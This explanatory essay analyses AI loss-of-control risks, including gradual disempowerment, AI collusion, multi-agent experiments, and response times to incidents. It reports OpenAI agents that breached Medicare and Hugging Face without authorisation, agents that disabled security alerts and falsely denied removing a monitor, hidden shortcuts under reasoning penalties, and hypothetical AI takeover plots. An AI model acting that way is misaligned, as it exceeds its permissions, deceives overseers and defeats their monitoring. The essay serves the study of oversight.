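Barak's essay surveys ways AI could go badly wrong over the next decade or so. People might use it to cause a catastrophe, it might escape control, a small group might use it to seize power, or authoritarian countries might overtake democracies. But if AI does turn out badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine.

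A precaution against one of these dangers can make another worse. Governments might prevent some misuse by restricting the best models to a few trusted users, but this would also concentrate power. Barak is wary of any measure that reduces competition among AI providers and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. Barak also argues that failures are more likely to go unnoticed inside a closed organisation than in a product with millions of users.

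In Barak's example of a "hot mess", job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies keep it for their most profitable customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government bars new models from general release, so the best ones run only inside AI companies and for national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. The early steps are all public, but the public then can't see the most capable AIs, and the war at the end could start in a day.

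Competition has its own dangers, such as the race in AI 2027 and sabotage between states.

### Would AIs respect human property?

Competing AIs would have to keep dealing with one another, which might give them a reason to leave people's possessions alone. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs would be less likely to rebel if they could own property under the same laws as people. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi lists these rights as earning wages, owning things such as land and stocks, and making contracts.

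Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't confiscate Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and win any war that followed. Assadi's main answer is that nobody else's property would then seem safe, so people would stop working and investing. AIs that robbed people would have the same problem, because each AI might be robbed next.

This reasoning doesn't require AIs to like people or need their labour. An earlier proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein assumes that AIs would still want to hire humans, so it offers less protection once AIs can do everything themselves. In the comparison above between fighting and trading, Assadi's argument makes *c*, the share of resources that a war would destroy, much larger, because it would include all the trade and investment that AIs lost by no longer trusting one another.

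Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, reply that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as people don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from his own hen. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, and could then judge who was trustworthy without considering how anyone had treated humans. Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

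Assadi's historical examples give some support to both sides. A man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, a far more sophisticated business, because the same laws apply to both. But Andrew Jackson's government took the Cherokees' land while settlers went on trusting their own property deeds. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake because other tribes then found American promises harder to believe, but the prospect of that loss of trust was not enough to prevent the seizure.

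Assadi thinks AIs are most likely to rob people if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society. The danger is smaller if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also include people. The argument therefore depends on a fairly slow takeoff. Assadi puts the chance of runaway software improvement at only 5 to 10 per cent, but made that estimate around the start of 2026, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

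Competing AIs could respect human property for decades and then suddenly stop. Each AI would respect it because it expected the others to do so. If they all came to expect a new rule that protected only AIs' property, none would gain by keeping to the old one. People could then lose everything within days, with no earlier decline as a warning.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* catastrophes, which are abrupt, large-scale events such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from *accumulative* ones, which begin with smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. These harms weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived causes a collapse.

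People might see all the smaller harms and still not know they were close to the point of no return. They would need to know how much more strain their institutions could bear, which is hard to measure before a shock. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds, so we can't use the hypothesis to estimate how long the process would take.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a decline that doesn't need a final shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers and taxpayers. Once AI does the work, companies no longer need employees, and a government can get its revenue from automated industry. Such a government could ignore its citizens, like a state that lives on oil money. Culture could change too. Until now, societies whose ideas made their people unproductive have fallen behind others, but they wouldn't if AI did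 all the producing. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist, because people who have lost their economic power find it harder to influence their government.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power, because a very small number of humans would still hold the wealth. If nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50 per cent.

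The critic also asks why the few dozen people who control the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would compete until they had all lost power. If their AIs were aligned, the AIs could give them truthful warnings. The critic guesses that total disempowerment with aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of the paper's authors replied that even loyal AI advisers might be unable to stop an arms race between their employers. He or she was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

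Part of this disagreement is about whose loss of control counts. If a few hundred owners and officials still decide what happens, humanity as a whole hasn't lost control. But most citizens would pass the point of no return when their strikes, protests and votes stopped having any effect.

### Getting richer while losing influence

The critic expects that a gradual decline would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. But people would first have to notice the problem, and they might not if their lives were improving.

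Suppose governments let AIs own property, and AIs start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth. They reinvest nearly everything they earn, so their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year. People spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. Both growth rates are invented for this example.

| Years from the start | People's wealth compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
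|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 99% |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 96% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 87% |
| 30 | 4.3 times | 64% |
| 40 | 7 times | 32% |

People get richer every year, and their share of the world's wealth hardly changes in the first decade. By the time it falls below a third, they are seven times as rich as at the start. Giving AIs property rights might therefore make a violent takeover less likely but weaken the critic's main safeguard, which is that humans own the capital.

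In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), people lose influence partly because they rely on measurements that become misleading. AI gets very good at goals with quick, measurable results, because it can try many methods and keep the ones that work. It is better at persuading voters than at helping them find out what is true, and better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. For a while, people can correct the worst problems by improving the measurements, but the systems eventually become too complicated for that. Police forces suppress complaints, and when investors try to use their profits to affect the world, their advisers convince them that they are succeeding. Christiano thinks there may not be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong.

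In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this situation to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than humans. He said people eventually could not take the work back, because almost everyone doing anything would be an AI that didn't want them to.

The comparison with ice sheets holds only if the loss is slow, people know what to measure, and there is time to reverse it. The early part of Christiano's story is slow. But income, public services and reported crime could all improve while people lost influence, so none of them would be a reliable warning sign, as temperature is for ice. People could track the share of wealth they hold, or how often officials reject an AI's advice, but nobody knows what levels would be dangerous.

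It is also doubtful that people could reverse the loss in time. In Christiano's account, automated systems resist large-scale reform because it would interfere with their goals, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. AI could help people organise, as the critic says, but only if they want honest advice. In the critic's own strongest version of gradual disempowerment, most people choose AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. Those who insist on the truth use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy.

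### How a slow decline could end suddenly

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a gradual process that ends in a sudden breakdown. Training might produce AIs that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain it. Giving more power to the AIs that seem nicest rewards them for seeming nice. Occasionally an AI fails badly. For example, an automated company might run off with its money. People deal with these failures, but they come to depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking AIs then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few failures, which spread.

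The breakdown requires only that the AIs fail at the same time, not that they agree to do so. Suppose that 1,000 automated systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about ten fail every month, and people get plenty of practice at repairing them. If they share a flaw that makes them fail together, the average is still ten a month, but the failures come 1,000 at a time, and people have a better than even chance of going five years without seeing one.

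In Christiano's scenario, people pass the point of no return when they can no longer reduce their dependence on AI before a large enough shock arrives. He gives no dates, but that point could come years before the breakdown, while everything seems to be working. Successful repairs could make the danger harder to see, because people who deal well with small failures might never get a medium-sized one as a warning. The breakdown could also come without destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

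AIs built on the same model can make the same mistake without communicating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to use and a warning that others might follow the tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents took 80 minutes on average and the people took 44. Choosing a road is a simple task, but the result suggests that a million AIs built on three or four models might make far fewer than a million independent judgements.

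### When AIs would cooperate against people

AIs might also cooperate deliberately, as the American and Chinese systems do in AI 2027. An AI that discovered a rival's plan to take over could demand a share of the gains instead of telling anyone. Rival AIs therefore protect people only if they would gain more by exposing a plot than by joining it.

Assadi points to two obstacles to a deal that even perfectly rational AIs would face. Each AI has reasons to hide its true strength, which makes it hard to agree on a fair division. Each also has to trust the others to keep the agreement later, when their power may have changed. AIs might solve both problems by jointly building a new AI to enforce the deal or pursue their combined goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not take part in such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Assadi thinks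 some AIs would have similar trouble, since one party might secretly put a back door in the new AI.

A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested an economic reason for AIs to merge. Copies with identical goals don't have to bargain with one another, so a country that let one AI run its whole economy might outcompete countries that prevented AI-run companies from merging. Ordinary economic competition could therefore leave that country without rival AIs to keep one another in check, before any AI had done anything hostile.

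The number of different models matters more than the number of AIs. If each of 100 AIs in a plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it to people, the plot has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. But if the 100 are copies of two models, and all copies of a model make the same choice, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Competition among providers would therefore help much less if most of them sold products built on the same model.

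### Experiments with groups of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how groups of AI agents behave when they have no reason to plot against anyone. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers tested five models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

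Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

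Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, and agents that saw a harmful result were less likely to try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the whole team a written safety specification. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

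*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where users competed for something, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. It compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. In teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

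Better instructions could remove the gap. In the clinic, three extra rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. Other settings needed different fixes, and no single fix worked in every setting.

Neither experiment involved AIs with hostile aims. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models working towards a shared goal, and used another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour. Paliskara and colleagues also used Claude to judge whether agents had consent, and didn't check its judgements against people's. But the results count against the idea that AIs would automatically keep one another in check, because agents often saw a problem and left it alone. The results are mildly reassuring about conspiracies, since agents that can't share a budget would probably struggle to organise a takeover. That may not last, because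 a leader and clearer instructions solved much of the coordination problem, and hostile AIs could use both.

The coordinator's success could also reduce the number of independent AIs. If one AI usually serves a group better than several do, hospitals, companies and governments have a practical reason to use just one. They might give up the protection of having several long before anyone thought of the choice as a question of safety.

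## How quickly people could notice and respond

People can't count on rival AIs to raise the alarm, so they have to respond themselves. A response has five steps. Somebody *detects* a sign of trouble, *interprets* it, and *reports* it to people with authority, who *decide* what to do. Then somebody *acts*. Together, these steps must take less time than the *warning period*, which runs from the first detectable sign to commitment.

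### The Medicare breach, step by step

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another health agency, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

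| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
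| 23 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 96 |

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered an earlier breach of Australian government websites only because this incident led it to review billions of past runs. The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't confirm the Hugging Face breach until five days after Hugging Face had made it public.

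OpenAI then spent 29 days investigating because it wanted to give Australia a full account. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived.

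Fixing the portal was relatively quick. Agency staff were working on it by 14 September, before the Prime Minister's office had heard of the breach. They could start that early because repairing one server doesn't require a national decision, whereas shutting down an AI that many companies depend on probably would.

The delay seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. But an agent that had kept its access would have had almost three months to use it before anyone warned the portal's owner.

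### What a reporting deadline would change

California has a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and New York will have a 72-hour deadline when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

If OpenAI had met the 72-hour deadline after finding the breach, the Prime Minister's office would have heard about it after 66 days instead of 92. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard after 78 days. Most of that time in either case is the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which a reporting deadline can't shorten.

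OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and urgently alerted staff. If that is right, detection might now take minutes. Faster detection alone would still have left the government needing 38 days to get the news to the Prime Minister's office. Adding a 72-hour deadline would have cut that to 12 days.

Whether a reporting deadline applies also depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI decided that its agent's access to the other health agency's site wasn't serious enough to disclose, because it seemed consistent with public access. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it might not have met either state's definition of a critical incident. Even if it had, the report would have gone to American state officials, not to Australia.

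### Comparing the response with the warning

The next table adds up the time each step takes in three imaginary responses. The first three figures for the slow response come from the Medicare breach, and all the other figures are invented.

| Step | Slow response | Live monitoring and a 72-hour deadline | Staff already authorised to shut the AI down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 54 days | 1 day | 1 hour |
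| Interpreting | 29 days | 3 days | 6 hours |
| Reporting | 9 days | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Deciding | 14 days | 5 days | 3 hours |
| Acting | 7 days | 1 day | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **113 days** | **12 days** | **12 hours** |

Subtracting each total from the warning period gives the time to spare:

| Warning period | Slow response | Live monitoring and deadline | Authorised staff |
|---|---|---|---|
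| 5 days | 108 days too late | 7 days too late | 4.5 days to spare |
| 4 months | 7 days to spare | 108 days to spare | Nearly 4 months to spare |
| 3 years | 2.7 years to spare | Nearly 3 years to spare | Nearly 3 years to spare |

If people have only days to respond, they can succeed only with arrangements they made beforehand. In Gwern's story, the staff on duty fail because they have no authority to shut anything down. Authorising staff in advance would solve that problem but make mistaken shutdowns more likely, and companies would resist those if they were expensive.

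With four months of warning, even the slow response can finish in time, but it has to work the first time. With three years, people could go through all five steps nine times. They could misread the first few incidents, or choose a remedy that fails, and still try again. This is the main advantage of a long warning period, provided that people learn from each attempt.

Some actions take much longer than a week. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If only a new law or treaty would be an adequate response to a danger, several months' warning may be too short, however good the monitoring is.

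People could also notice a problem quickly and still make the wrong decision. In AI 2027, people have about three months to act on the evidence against Agent-4, but the oversight committee votes to keep using it.

### What developers can see today

The totals above assume that there is a sign to detect and that somebody recognises it. OpenAI's disclosures are some of the best evidence on whether this happens. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, so the public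 learned of most cases several months after they happened.

In two later cases, agents disabled monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing software on 3 October. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to the monitor to match an example it was copying, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

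Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this might be "benign" over-persistence, or trying too hard to finish a task, but that it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the company didn't consider these its most severe incidents. OpenAI disclosed the incidents about two weeks after they were discovered. It had taken much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

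An agent can therefore disable an alarm without planning to escape. Whether it meant to escape matters a great deal for deciding how to respond, but the security team receives no alert either way. A developer also can't rely on asking the agent what it did. The obvious remedy is to run the monitor where the agent can't change it. Discussing the summer's breaches, a security executive quoted by Smalley and Greig similarly called for independent enforcement and strong isolation.

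Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This is useful only if the model writes down what matters, and training can change that. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

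Counting only the open discussions of shortcuts would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Someone reading the reasoning to catch shortcuts would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three after it. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The model may not have intended to deceive anyone, because the penalty discouraged it from mentioning shortcuts whether or not it stopped taking them.

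More monitoring can also make alerts slower to interpret. If a company checks a billion runs and its monitor wrongly flags one in a million, it gets 1,000 false alarms. At an hour each, one person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks to investigate them. A more sensitive monitor might flag a dangerous agent sooner, but people might take longer to find that alert among thousands of false ones.

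These cases are weak evidence about takeover. The agents in the Medicare and monitoring incidents were trying to finish ordinary tasks, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they had a long-term plan to gain power. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. An AI that hid its aims until it could win would be harder to detect than any of these agents.

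The number of published cases is also a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. A company that searches harder will find more, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, and nobody can count the cases that every search missed. The incidents do show that even a leading developer can overlook an agent's break-in for almost two months when the agent isn't known to have tried to hide it.

### How serious is a loss of control?

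People who detect an incident also have to judge how serious it is. In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues propose two scales for this. *Severity* depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on these scales and distinguished three degrees of loss of control:

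- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The damage is below the economic threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

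The Medicare breach was a deviation. Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations from loss of control partly because officials who hear every deviation called a loss of control may stop taking the term seriously.

The degree of an incident can depend on how fast people respond. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, might count as a deviation if engineers remove it on the first day. If they find it three months later, after it has spread to hospitals and power companies, containing it could be slow and very expensive. The early signs might be identical in both cases, so an official couldn't tell the degree from the first report alone.

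The degrees also describe outcomes, not when those outcomes become unavoidable. In AI 2027's race ending, an official would see no sign of even a bounded loss for about two years after the point of no return. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their classification because it is so uncertain, which makes a takeover that kept people alive and comfortable hard to classify.

Their practical advice is mostly to limit what an AI could do before anyone responds. Developers should ask whether an AI needs each tool or connection, give it only the permissions its task requires, and consider whether a failure could spread to other systems. An agent with no live internet access can't break into a government portal, even if its developer would be slow to notice an attempt. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI removed live internet access from its research environments and gave agents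 stored copies of web pages instead.

Stix and colleagues also want governments to have emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. They think these will be necessary even if researchers solve alignment, because a capable AI could still malfunction. A government could test its plan with an exercise based on the Medicare breach. Someone would send a warning to a public inbox on a Thursday, and officials would measure how long it took to reach a person who could order a shutdown. The exercise would show where messages are delayed, but not whether leaders would accept the consequences of a real shutdown.

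### Amodei's case for slowing down

People can also gain time by slowing AI development. Amodei argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing the recent acceleration in AI progress and the Hugging Face breach. In that incident, a group of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

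If the Hugging Face breach was the first sign of that danger, the warning period would be less than about 14 months. That is enough time for three rounds of the slow response in the worked example, but probably not to negotiate a treaty.

Amodei thought slowing AI development made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those problems directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

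The plan in that essay would place outside evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having such evaluators. Evaluators could shorten the early steps of a response, since one who saw an incident in the logs wouldn't have to wait for the company to finish its own investigation.

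In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns these ideas into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. A government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one used only inside the company. Amodei also welcomes a new hotline for reporting incidents between the United States and China, which could speed up warnings between the two countries where delay might be most dangerous.

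### How much time the proposals would gain

The most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to develop future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimate for white-collar work is close to Gould and Bostock's for superintelligence.

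Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout a takeoff, the same two milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively. The company has also delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the estimate is slightly low. The training delay has less effect because research continues in the meantime, and the company can use whatever it discovers when the run starts. A waiting period, by contrast, makes researchers work with older AI.

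Two months is shorter than the slow 113-day response but five times as long as the 12-day one. Slowing down therefore helps a government more if it has already shortened its response.

A waiting period also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. OpenAI took 83 days to find the Medicare breach, investigate it and send its email. If evaluators took that long to find and explain a fault in a new model, a 60-day waiting period would end before they finished, and a 90-day one would leave them a week to act.

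### Objections to Amodei's plan

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks the plan is far too weak. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States couldn't gain that time by slowing down alone. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

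The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ten years would be enough for even a slow political response, but leaders would have to make the agreement within a few years. One reader objected that the scenario assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader thought politicians were more likely to take over the AI companies, which would be simpler to explain to voters.

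Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also wants more caution. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's safety practices will push other companies to match them in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He says Amodei asserts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough without arguing for this.

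Other critics think slowing down could let China overtake the United States. Amodei partly shares this concern, and it is one reason he rejects a pause. But he argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the government can slow China by restricting its access to chips. This argument may justify a delay of several months, though it is much less convincing for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

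In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to who is making the argument, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company could benefit from rules that hold back its competitors, even if its chief executive, Amodei, is sincere. His call for legislation partly answers this objection, but until a law passes, Anthropic sets its own waiting period and decides whether to keep to it.
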